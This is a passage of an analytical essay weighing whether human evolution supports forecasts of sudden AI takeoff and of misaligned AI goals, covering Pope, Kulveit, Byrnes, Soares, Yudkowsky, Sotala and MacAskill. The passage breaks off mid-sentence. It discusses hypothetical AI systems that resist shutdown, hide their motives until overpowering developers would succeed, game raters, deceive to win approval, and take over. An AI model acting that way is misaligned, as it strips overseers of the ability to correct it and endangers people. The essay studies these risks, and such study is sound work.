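The first of the four steps set out earlier holds only loosely. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but *few changes* can mean several hundred in succession, enough for gradual improvement to produce an enormous gap. How far the second step holds for individuals depends on how much of the gap culture explains.

The third step holds only in a limited form. Human brains show that modest changes can open up many fields at once, but those changes happened in an animal whose ancestors had gained almost nothing from science or technology. The human case is not evidence that an equally large gain remains in an AI system whose developers have been looking for such gains all along.

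Evolution therefore does not support the fourth step. That step requires a powerful system to arrive before weaker ones have delivered most of the gain, either because developers overlooked a powerful change for long enough or because they met a sufficiently abrupt threshold. Ngo and Yudkowsky describe plausible ways for this to happen, and their best examples, neglected neural networks and the Wright brothers, come from the history of technology.

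## Whether culture explains the human gap

Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from cumulative culture rather than from individual brains. Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass down and improve over generations until it exceeds what any one person could invent. Several writers think it explains most of the gap. On their account, the brains of human ancestors improved gradually, and the sudden change came when what those brains learned began to accumulate across generations. If these writers are right, a small change in brain design need not have made individual minds vastly more capable, and the third step of the takeoff argument loses much of its support.

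In 1854 a United States Navy party under Isaac Strain got lost in the Darien jungle of Panama, and several of the men starved. The Cuna people had prospered in the same jungle for centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the episode to show how much human survival depends on knowledge passed down from earlier generations. Strain's men had big brains and language and were used to cooperating, but they did not invent fishhooks or canoes, or work out which fruits were safe to eat.

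Henrich's theory also contains a feedback loop. As know-how grows, natural selection favours larger brains that learn better from others, and those brains sustain still more know-how. Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of hominin brains that improvements in the brain's design had made extra tissue worth the energy it uses, but a growing stock of things to learn could have had the same effect.

### Hanson's version

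*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which reprints their 2008 debate and some later posts, shows that Yudkowsky raised the subject of accumulation first. He wrote in June 2008 that what a cat's brain learns is "thrown away" when the cat dies, so cats' brains have had little cumulative effect on the world. Human skills accumulate because people pass them on through language and writing. Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's account of farming and industry, but said he did not know enough about the first humans to comment.

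Yudkowsky had argued that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered, citing as one reason that humans completely dominate chimpanzees. In July 2011, a few days after debating him in person, Hanson replied that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. He said chimpanzees have some culture, but not enough. Language made human culture more precise and portable, he argued, and humans had more use for culture because their hands were free and they ranged more widely.

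Hanson added that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. He gave no model of this threshold, but copying accuracy alone could produce one. Suppose a technique has 20 steps and fails if the learner gets any of them wrong. If learners get each step right 90% of the time, about 12% of them will learn the whole technique. At 99%, about 82% will. A two-step technique does fairly well either way (81% and 98%). A modest improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a species keeps its long techniques.

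Hanson concludes that human dominance does not require a large advantage in brain architecture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain. He says that evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would influence his view.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society. Hanson answered that humans have domesticated very few species, and that most animals refuse orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. This reply is less convincing, because a willing chimpanzee would presumably still be unable to learn algebra. Any cultural explanation has to allow for some difference between human and chimpanzee brains, since a brain must be able to absorb a culture to benefit from it. Experiments on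 apes and children can help show how large that difference is.

### Pope's argument from lost learning

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), is the most detailed use of the cultural account against the takeoff argument. It won a first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments about AI.

Pope begins with an ordinary animal species. Over their lives, the animals of one generation together take many billions of small learning steps, but what they learned disappears when they die. The next generation inherits only their genes, whose frequencies have changed only slightly. Humans go through the same cycle, except that they pass on some of what they learned before they die. Their children start with better material to learn from and can add to it.

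The difference matters because brains learn much faster than gene pools change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

2 × 20 × 31.6 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates per person per generation.

He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture:

1.26 billion / 10,000 ≈ 126,000.

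On this way of counting, natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope infers that if a species could preserve even a little of what it learns, its knowledge would grow rapidly even if its brains hardly improved.

The calculation assumes that one update in a brain accomplishes as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain's update probably accomplishes more. But a brain may adjust only a few connections in half a second, while a generation of natural selection tests every individual in a population and shifts the frequency of many genes at once. On the other hand, a single mutation can need hundreds of generations to spread. Nobody has measured the exchange rate, and the result depends heavily on it:

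| Share of learning passed on | If a generation of selection equals 1 brain update | If it equals 1,000 updates | If it equals 1 million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 million | 12,600 | 12.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Pope's figure) | 126,000 | 126 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 | 1.3 | 0.001 |

The numbers in the table are the speed of cultural change divided by the speed of genetic change. Pope's share of one in 10,000 is also a guess. People mostly learn things their parents had already learned, such as how to walk or recognise faces, and relearning them adds nothing to shared knowledge.

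Recorded history is better support for his claim. Fewer than about 600 generations separate the first farmers from the Moon landings, and the human brain changed little over that period. Culture now clearly changes much faster than genes. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect this, but it can't establish when culture began to change faster or whether lost learning was the only thing limiting other animals.

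Pope also addresses Yudkowsky's question of why so many human abilities appeared together. He attributes their breadth to science and other cultural work that kept extending what people could learn from, rather than to a small change in the brain. This fits the long delay between modern brains and modern chemistry. But part of Yudkowsky's point still holds, because brains that evolved in hunter-gatherers could learn chemistry once somebody had worked it out.

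### Why AI training has no such reserve

Pope sees the learning that animals lost at death as an enormous unused reserve. AI developers would have a similar one if they put billions of steps into training a network, deleted it, made one small change to the design and began again. Instead, they use most of their computing power for one large training run and choose its settings with small runs. For example, OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run.

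Developers do discard earlier computation, since they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that reusing it would save little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as its predecessor. If the factor is ten, all earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Even if the factor is only two, they used about as much as the newest, so perfect reuse would double the computing power behind it, far short of a 100,000-fold increase.

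Researchers have tried methods closer to the evolutionary arrangement. In model-agnostic meta-learning, an outer search looks for starting parameters from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. The inner learning used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer search. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, a later paper that Pope cites, reached about the same performance with almost all of the inner learning removed. He takes this as evidence that developers have little reason to build anything with an imbalance between inner and outer learning as extreme as evolution's.

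The argument concerns wasted computation, but AI might improve suddenly in other ways. One commenter objected that a better algorithm could give a single training run important new abilities without a vast increase in computing power. Pope agreed that this was more likely than a repeat of the human mechanism, but he claims that such a jump would have a different cause, so the human case is no evidence for it.

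He allows for two routes to fast takeoff. First, AI systems may help build better AI systems, and he expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more to AI research than humans do. Second, AI systems may seek out their own new training data. For instance, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists do.

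Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human transition, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Researchers can also study early forms of both in existing systems. He also doubts that an AI could become competent in a new field without data from that field. If he is right, the need for data would keep the gains from spreading to every field at once. But a hundredfold speed-up, though only a thousandth of Pope's figure for culture, would still compress decades of progress into months.

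### Kulveit's reply

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Pope got the biology wrong, because animals have many ways of passing on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Since evolution has found such channels repeatedly, Kulveit finds it surprising that a huge and easy gain from improving them would have remained.

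Kulveit's most specific evidence is mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex do this. Kulveit thinks they can allow parents to pass on a great deal of learned behaviour to their offspring. If monkeys had this ability and still had little culture, something else must have held them back. However, a neuron's response to a watched action does not show how much a young monkey can learn by watching, and an animal may copy a movement without understanding its purpose.

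Pope replied that the animal channels already carry as much as they can. Such a channel gives every generation the same fixed advantage, whereas human culture lets the advantage grow. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation, which makes 1,000 units after 1,000 generations. A channel that always carries 500 units from parent to child raises that total to 1,500, but the total still grows by one unit per generation. If each generation can instead add 50 units to what it received, the total reaches 51,000.

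This answers the observation that other animals learn from their parents, but doesn't explain why the channels they learn through stopped growing. Kulveit thinks the channels had room to spare, but the benefit to the animals of sending more through them didn't outweigh the drawbacks. In his view, some other change then made learning from others more valuable, and human ancestors became better at it afterwards. The order of these changes can't be inferred from the abilities of people today, because human genes have been evolving alongside culture for something like ten thousand generations. He compares this to the domestication of dogs, where nobody concludes from the fact that chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves that their ancestors had an unused reserve of tameness.

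Kulveit suggests that culture was a new search process. Ideas and techniques vary, spread from brain to brain and compete, as genes do. An idea's reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of new people who pick it up from each person who holds it. Ideas die out if this number stays below 1 and spread if it stays above 1, like the neutrons in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile.

Suppose 1,000 people know a technique, and each round of teaching replaces those who know it with their pupils. With a reproduction number of 0.9, about 5 people know it after 50 rounds (1,000 × 0.9^50). With 1.1, about 117,000 do, which is more than 20,000 times as many. The two reproduction numbers differ by less than a quarter, and a slightly better memory or a slightly larger group could account for that. Gradual improvement in brains could thus have led to a sudden change in what the species as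 a whole could do. Even then, the number of people who know the technique grows by only 10% per round. When the reproduction number passes 1, decline turns into growth, but no one abruptly becomes more capable.

Once such a search was running, it could find advantages that genetic evolution had not found, such as fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. Kulveit compares this to a fantasy world in which a human ancestor who repeats a particular 128-bit string gains a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Human ancestors might have been easily able to pass on 128 bits for millions of years without ever finding the right ones. If human history resembled this, the change came from a discovery, and AI developers could also make a sudden discovery.

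Pope later conceded that many other conditions may have been necessary, and claimed only that any complete explanation must include an unused reserve of some kind. Kulveit replied that this version was more likely to be true but too general to have clear consequences for AI. That seems right, because Pope's forecast of no jump follows from a specific claim, that natural selection wasted nearly all the learning it produced. Developers can check whether they are wasting learning too, but they can't check for a reserve that could be anything, including a good idea that nobody has had.

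### How strong the evidence must be

Pope compared evolution to EVO-Inc, an imaginary car maker whose cars sometimes explode because the company uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers learn nothing from this about the safety of their own cars. Similarly, Pope argued, if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should not cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress at all, even as an illustration.

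Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thought this standard far too strict. If a company had come to dominate the car market while selling cars with landmines for hubcaps, that would be a reason to worry about whether companies in general notice obvious dangers. People learn about one case from another even though some of the causes nearly always differ. Mowshowitz also argued that if civilization had taken millions of years of slow, steady gains to reach its present state, people would surely count that as evidence against jumps in AI, so the actual history should count as some evidence for them.

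Pope answered that the human jump is almost no evidence that learning systems have a general tendency towards sudden jumps. He thinks the loss of learning between generations, followed by the arrival of culture, made the human jump almost certain with or without such a tendency, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He considers the slow civilization that Mowshowitz imagined close to impossible, and said it would overturn nearly everything he believes about how learning processes gain ability.

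Pope applies the rule correctly, but his conclusion requires him to be almost certain of the mechanism. As with Christiano's explanation, the size of the possible update depends on how probable the rival account is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Pope is right about the mechanism, and that if he is wrong, the jump had only a 10% chance of happening without a general tendency. The probability of the jump without the tendency is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and someone who began with 20% confidence in the tendency should raise it to at most 28%. Kulveit's doubts about the biology therefore make evolution evidence for the tendency again, but only weak evidence.

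Mowshowitz accepted that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanism instead of the example. But he observed that most people would not have found the mechanism obvious before they saw the result. Pope judged the jump inevitable already knowing that it had happened, which is a good reason to be less confident than he is in a probability near 1.

### What culture needs besides transmission

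Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but objects that Pope describes only part of how culture works. Byrnes says progress requires a source of new variants, a way of selecting the better ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which further variants build on those that succeeded. Biological evolution has all three, and so does science. People propose ideas and pass them on, the community keeps the ideas that seem true or useful, and later scientists build on those.

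According to Byrnes, Pope's argument considers only how ideas are transmitted. Humans transmit a great deal and other animals very little. Language models are like humans because they train on most of what humans have written so, on this argument, they have already made a jump like the human one. Byrnes replies that an AI can absorb everything people know and still be unable to go far beyond it. To go further, it must judge which new ideas are coherent, then retain them and build on them.

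His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They make progress because they can tell promising ideas from bad ones. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero also improved without human data, but it could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. Fields such as law, military strategy and philosophy have no comparable rules for judging success.

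Pope had written elsewhere about selection, arguing that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. It generates many answers, scores them and trains on the best. In most fields, he expects the scores will eventually stop tracking real quality, ending the gains. Byrnes thinks this underrates human judgement, which improves with practice. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important, even if they never use a computer to check a proof.

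They also disagree about new data, which matters for the second route Pope allows. Byrnes rejects counting an AI's experiments as a measure of how far it has advanced. Researchers use good theories to choose which experiments are worth doing and to interpret the results, and some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others. Much published data also still needs better analysis. If he is right, the need for experiments would slow a capable AI less than Pope expects, although it would still slow work in fields where existing data is not enough to choose between theories.

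Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can drop the false belief for good, and textbook writers remove discredited ideas before the next generation studies them. Models at the time could correct themselves within a conversation, but the correction did not last beyond it. He therefore expected a later transition in which AI systems would gain open-ended learning in every field. He thought this might happen in a single training run with a better method, but he would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years.

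### Where a jump in AI would now lie

The cultural account seriously weakens the inference from the gap between humans and apes to a sudden leap in a single AI system's ability. If much of the human advantage comes from accumulated knowledge, then the gap between a modern society and a troop of chimpanzees greatly overstates the gap between human and chimpanzee brains. Language models also receive much of that knowledge in training, so they do not have to build it up from almost nothing, as human ancestors did.

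But in the cultural account, a small change still has enormous consequences. Somewhat better copying, or a reproduction number that rose just above 1, started a process that eventually put people on the Moon. Yudkowsky could accept this and say that culture was only the means by which the gain arrived. AI would reach the corresponding point when systems began to build on one another's work without people selecting the results. Unlike human teachers, these systems could copy what they learned exactly and share it immediately.

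The size of the jump this would cause depends on how fast improvements were already accumulating. Before human culture began, they came mainly from genetic change, which is extremely slow. AI systems would be joining human researchers, who already accumulate knowledge quickly. If AI systems added to knowledge ten times as fast as those researchers do, the speedup would transform the world but would still be tiny compared with Pope's factor of 100,000.

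How suddenly progress would speed up depends on whether partial success is useful. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, and AI systems add 10, 30, 90, 270 and 810 units in successive years. Total annual progress then rises from 110 to 130, 190, 370 and 910, which gives plenty of warning. If the AI systems instead add 10 units a year until a new training method supplies the missing judgement, the annual total could jump from 110 to 910 at once.

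Gradual progress seems more likely while people can supply the abilities that AI systems lack. A system that only generates ideas is already useful to a researcher who can select among them, whereas early humans had no one to supply the abilities they lacked. A jump becomes more plausible if human judgement is the slowest part of the work, because progress would then stay close to the human pace until AI systems no longer needed that judgement.

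## From human indifference to genetic fitness to the goals of AI

Even if AI ability grows gradually, people need to know what AI systems will use it for. The alignment argument addresses this question. Its proponents came to rely more heavily on the comparison with evolution, which was an illustration in a technical paper in 2019 and the main precedent for a forecast of disaster by 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book uses it as one part of a longer case. Critics and defenders of the argument often have different versions in mind.

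### Why a search process would produce a planner

AI safety writers once called inner optimizers "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues replaced it because it made the systems sound too human, but they kept evolution as an illustration. A plant carries out responses that natural selection built into it, while a person can also search for new ways to get what they want, which is how people came to build computers. Because people do not want genetic success for its own sake, this ability to search also lets them do very badly by natural selection's criterion.

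The paper also explains why a search process might produce something that searches. Let an outer optimizer have a fixed amount of effort, P, and let its product face N situations that each need different behaviour. The optimizer can prepare a response to every situation in advance, but then it has to divide its effort N ways. Alternatively, it can spend an amount f(x) on a general ability to search, which adds x units of effort in whatever situation comes up. The total effort behind the behaviour in each situation is

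(P − f(x)) / N + x

The paper leaves f unspecified. If f(x) is x² and P is 10,000, these are the best choices:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Prepared effort per situation | Share from inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The more varied the environment, the more useful it is to build a planner. This is only a toy model, but it fits the contrast between plants and people, and AI developers also want systems that can handle tasks they haven't encountered before.

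Brains were under another pressure towards planning that probably does not apply to neural networks. Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, so it favours compact designs. A general search procedure is a compact way to produce a lot of behaviour. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts each parameter of a network directly. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that deep learning has no equivalent of the DNA bottleneck, so evolution may have had a stronger tendency to produce planners than AI training does.

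They see inner misalignment as dangerous because a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". In 2019 they presented this as a possibility and said nobody understood the problem well enough to know how hard it would be to fix.

### What corrects a belief and what corrects a goal

Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic by 2022. On 1 April of that year, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, had adopted a strategy of "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Later that year he set out his reasons in a numbered list, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*.

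Yudkowsky treats human evolution as the only known case of an outer optimizer producing a general intelligence, and he expects AI training to miss its target as evolution did. He thinks the first high-scoring designs that a search finds will not aim at the criterion underlying the score.

His reason is a difference between beliefs and goals. When a system has a false belief, reality "hits back", in Yudkowsky's phrase. A system that is wrong about heat, for example, will make mistakes in cooking, engine design and weather forecasting, and training can correct each of them. The corrections also agree with one another, because there is one right answer about heat.

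Goals do not have to converge in this way. A system whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to win approval can understand the world equally well. As long as users can tell which answers are true, training does not favor either system, but the two will behave differently once users can no longer tell.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on which situations training includes. If two goals lead to different actions in a fraction d of the training situations, the chance that n situations drawn at random never reveal the difference is

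(1 − d)^n

For d = 1/1,000 and n = 10,000, the chance is about 0.005%. If d is zero, the chance stays at 100% however long training lasts. More training can therefore expose a goal that occasionally causes bad behaviour during training, but not one that causes it only in situations that don't occur in training.

According to MIRI's essay, training is bound to leave out the most dangerous circumstances, because developers can't give a powerful system a real chance to kill its operators and then correct it if it does. The people who score answers during training also make systematic mistakes. A system that has learned to predict those mistakes will sometimes outscore an honest one, so training can favour the wrong goal.

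However, the contrast between beliefs and goals is less sharp during training than the essay suggests. Developers' scores correct a goal that produces bad behaviour, much as prediction errors correct a false belief. False beliefs also survive if nothing tests them. The contrast is sharpest after training, when a system may keep learning about the world while nobody scores its motives. Natural selection never stopped acting on human motives, but it takes many generations, and inventions can change people's lives within one. Developers can retrain a system much faster, if they notice the problem while they are still in control.

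Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which many kinds of training will find, and that alignment has no such core. He concludes: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." The claim about alignment is more doubtful, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a pretrained language model already has concepts of what its developers want it to value.

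### The sharp left turn

Soares built his own 2022 forecast around this idea. He expects some AI system to start working well far outside the conditions of its training, with enough mastery of physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world. He predicts that its good behaviour will then prove shallow. In his view, the system need not redesign itself to reach this point, since humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their brains.

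Soares starts from the fact that apes ate because they were hungry. They could not have worked out that food would help them reproduce. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they still ate out of hunger and used their reasoning to get better meals. Clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly any want to replace the pleasure of eating with calculations about their genes.

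Soares compares good thinking to a well that AI systems slide into from many different kinds of training. Their methods become more alike as they slide in, because accurate reasoning is useful for almost anything. But this doesn't determine what goals they use that reasoning for, and Soares sees no comparable well that draws a system towards its developers' goals.

To show what could go wrong, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft*. They also answer moral questions well, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities leap ahead. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because clear thinking serves any goal, but its training to accept being shut down fails,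 because being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal. So, in his account, greater ability undermines some of the safeguards and also leaves the goal uncorrected.

The takeoff argument gives a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capability. When people suggest to Soares that other developers would have nearly as capable systems by then, he replies that natural selection went on working as it always had, and then one species used machines to far exceed every other animal in speed, altitude and the weight it could carry. A similar jump would give an AI system options it never had in training, and this distribution shift would expose any goal that had only happened to match the training criterion.

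Yudkowsky also describes a human takeoff of about 50,000 years and says that people were still reproducing much as before when farming began, some 40,000 years into it. Contraception and much other technology then arrived in one late burst, and many of the conditions that had tied human drives to reproduction stopped holding at about the same time. He expects that a sharp gain in AI ability will likewise break many safeguards at once.

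A system meets new situations whether its ability grows gradually or suddenly, and a sudden gain would do little harm to a system with the right goals. But a sudden gain leaves developers less time to learn from failures. If ten safeguards fail one after another over five years, developers can study each failure in a system they still control, but they cannot do that if all ten fail in a week.

Yudkowsky replies that some failures will appear only in dangerous systems, even if progress is gradual. For example, a system has no reason to act on a plan to overpower its developers until the plan would work, and it may hide its motives until then. Human evolution does not support this part of the forecast. Natural selection has no beliefs about human motives, so no human ancestor could have gained by deceiving it. The case for AI deception has to rest on other arguments and on the behaviour of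 AI systems.

The forecast is also hard to test in advance. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist remarks that ancestral humans would have seemed to do a good job of maximizing inclusive fitness. If so, good behaviour before the shift is weak evidence of good behaviour after it. For example, if a system with the right goal passes a safety test 99% of the time and one with the wrong goal passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system has the right goal by only 1.1.

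Soares accepts this consequence and says that good answers to moral questions will not reassure him. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger. He concedes that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, but he doesn't say which thresholds.

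### Sucralose and ice cream

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the analogy to general readers in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter responds to the natural thought that developers who keep selecting friendly AI systems will end up with friendly ones.

One of its examples is the taste for sweet food. People invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, so they can now satisfy the taste without the nourishment that made it useful.

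The book also imagines aliens who study human ancestors and try to predict what their descendants will eat. The aliens could work out that humans would like fat, sugar and salt, but they would be unlikely to predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and flakes of salt fits that description at least as well. The conclusion of the earlier versions of the argument was that a trained system's goal would differ from the training criterion. The ice cream example illustrates a further claim, that even engineers who knew roughly what a system liked could not predict what it would choose once it had many more options.

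Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says that many of the book's examples don't quite make sense. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that eating sucralose doesn't keep anyone from having children and may even help people reproduce. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar leads to obesity, which damages health and fertility, and sucralose satisfies that taste without the calories.

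Sucralose shows that people can satisfy a drive without getting the benefit that led natural selection to favour it. But this mismatch does little harm and may even help, so it is no reason to expect that such mismatches are usually disastrous. Contraception is a better example, because it directly reduces the number of children people have.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

All these versions assume that natural selection shaped humans for a single thing. The writer Kaj Sotala disputes this, arguing that natural selection favours particular traits in particular environments, and that fitness is only a measure of how strongly it favours them.

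In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them. One gene sets their colour, and every moth carries two copies of it. To begin with, 120 copies are of a pale variant and 80 are of a dark one. The breeder selects all 36 moths that have two pale copies, 36 of the 48 that have one of each, and 8 of the 16 that have two dark copies. If every chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each variant is therefore

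pale: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

A breeder who selects for pale moths wants them to be pale. It would be odd to say the breeder wants them to be fit, since any trait the breeder selects for has high fitness by definition. In nature, which trait is favoured can also change. Factory soot gave dark moths better camouflage in English cities, and pale moths regained the advantage when the air cleared.

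Sotala concludes that we should expect minds to pursue what natural selection favoured in their ancestors, and he thinks human minds do. People want sex, but they also want to have and protect children, and these desires have lasted through enormous changes in how people live. People who choose not to have children are usually giving more weight to other desires that natural selection also favoured. An AI system trained towards one fixed thing would not have this mix of competing desires. On this reading, human history is weak evidence that trained goals survive a large gain in ability. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects more bluntly that evolution is not a person and has no goals, though it allows that one can restate the argument by treating evolution as a training score.

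The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that targets drift in reinforcement learning too. A Go program that trains against other programs may at first win with a crude tactic, then start losing with it once its opponents learn the defence. Training then stops favouring the tactic, but it rewards winning throughout. Gao thinks survival and reproduction play the same role for the moths as winning does for the program. Soot and birds determine which colour is better, but a colour spreads only because it helps moths survive and reproduce.

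Sotala answered that a Go program's training always pushes it directly towards winning positions, whereas natural selection gave humans a mixture of desires, some closely tied to reproduction, such as wanting children, and others only loosely, such as wanting to make art. Gao doubted that AlphaGo has a single overall aim. He guessed that it has many separate drives for different kinds of position, but said this was hard to settle without better tools for looking inside networks.

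Another participant argued that natural selection can favour conditional traits, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. In principle, "do whatever maximizes fitness" is a very long list of such conditions. But a brain that could work through the list would have used too much energy and made too many mistakes, so simpler drives evolved instead. Natural selection had no further step that could have singled out fitness itself as the goal. Similarly, a training run favours whatever simple motives happen to produce high scores.

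This seems to answer the objection about moving targets, though Sotala is right that humans largely kept their old drives. Gao agrees and says the argument depends on this, because old drives have new effects in new surroundings. The size of these effects is still in dispute. Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that a trained system may drift some unknown distance from what its developers wanted. He rejects the stronger claim that human history shows it will drift so far that its behaviour barely resembles the original aim.

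Gao thinks the weak version is enough, because abstract drives can produce completely new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about others, but those motives led them to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have easily understood why anyone would want to eradicate it. He thinks people would generally be happy with the result if AI systems extended their motives in such a recognizable way. That is reassuring if a system's original motives were good. But if a system behaved well in training only because it wanted approval, extending that motive faithfully could lead it to deceive people.

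### MacAskill's criticism and Gillen's defence

The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, thinks evolution is a good way to give a layperson the gist of AI training but a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. AI developers will be trying to produce systems that behave well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas natural selection had no goal of producing beings that would maximize their genetic fitness in such surroundings.

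He also lists several advantages developers have. They can observe a system in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can shape a single mind throughout its training, whereas natural selection could only act on random variations in genes. They have tools that give a partial view of what happens inside a network. They can also train against a general desire to multiply or gain power, which natural selection strongly favored.

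Jeremy Gillen, who defends the book, thinks MacAskill is attacking an argument the book does not make. On Gillen's reading, the analogy and several examples from AI systems support the modest claim that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well. The book then adds the premises that some of these complications are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and some may appear only after a system has reasoned for a long time, revised its own aims or built new AI systems. The book itself says the danger would be much smaller if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution.

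MacAskill's list is directly relevant to these added premises, because tests and internal examination help developers spot complications, and detailed training helps fix them. Gillen replies that language models still behave strangely in ways their developers did not intend, so current methods are not working well enough. He also says that MacAskill ignores the most difficult complications, which arise late.

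One critic thought Gillen was reading too much precision into a popular book. Gillen had limited the analogy to an uninterrupted training run, but developers inspect the results and make changes, and the critic couldn't remember the book carefully discussing what happens when they do. Gillen thought readers could work that out from the claims that odd goals are hard to detect and that fixes often fail in new situations.

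Gillen's description of the structure is convincing, but it makes evolution much less important. If the analogy supports only the claim that training has complicated effects, then he and MacAskill hardly disagree about evolution, and their disagreement is over whether developers can find and repair bad goals in time. Human evolution offers little evidence on that, because natural selection has no step in which minds are examined or repaired before they enter the world.

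A commenter who defended the analogy argued that MacAskill overlooks a limit of testing. Humans went from having few options to having a great many, and a powerful AI system would too, but developers can't easily reproduce that change in a test. You learn little from testing how somebody would behave as emperor of the galaxy if they can see that it is a test. A MIRI researcher agreed with MacAskill that careful training could make a system somewhat robust to new conditions, but predicted that the first companies to build human-level AI would not be careful enough. The human case has no bearing on that prediction.

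In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1% and 40%. He favours a wide range of measures against it, including ways to slow AI development. He also said the book's arguments were worse than he had expected.

### How much the analogy can establish

The human case shows that goals can differ from the criterion that shaped them, since even on Sotala's account hardly anyone wants to maximize inclusive genetic fitness. Researchers can also test for such differences in experiments.

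It is harder to say whether trained goals will differ from the intended ones by default. Some difference is almost certain, since no training process is perfect, so the question is whether the difference will be large enough to matter. The human case is evidence that it will be only to the extent that the same causes operate in AI training. Early humans' lack of any concept of fitness has no close counterpart in AI training, but several goals can still earn the same score. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers now have much more direct evidence about how AI systems extend their training to new situations, and that even if this evidence is poor, it is much better than an analogy. This seems right, so the human case should play only a modest part in any current estimate.

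The analogy does not show that the difference will be catastrophic. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. That follows only if the system can overpower people and its goals leave almost no room for them. Soares told Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect if AI systems don't care about them at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

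Nothing in human evolution corresponds to this outcome. People's use of contraception did not harm natural selection, which has no interests. Humans' treatment of other species is a closer parallel to the danger Soares describes, but natural selection never favored looking after those species, whereas developers do train AI systems to help people. The prediction of catastrophe therefore depends on separate arguments about power, resources and how little a system might care about people.

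### One event behind both arguments

The takeoff argument and the alignment argument interpret the same event, so a mistake about that event can undermine both, even if someone who finds both persuasive feels that each makes the other more credible.

To see the effect, take someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that human evolution is a good guide to AI development. If it is, they give each conclusion an 80% chance of being true, and if it isn't, 20%. Within each case they treat the two conclusions as independent. Each conclusion then has an overall probability of

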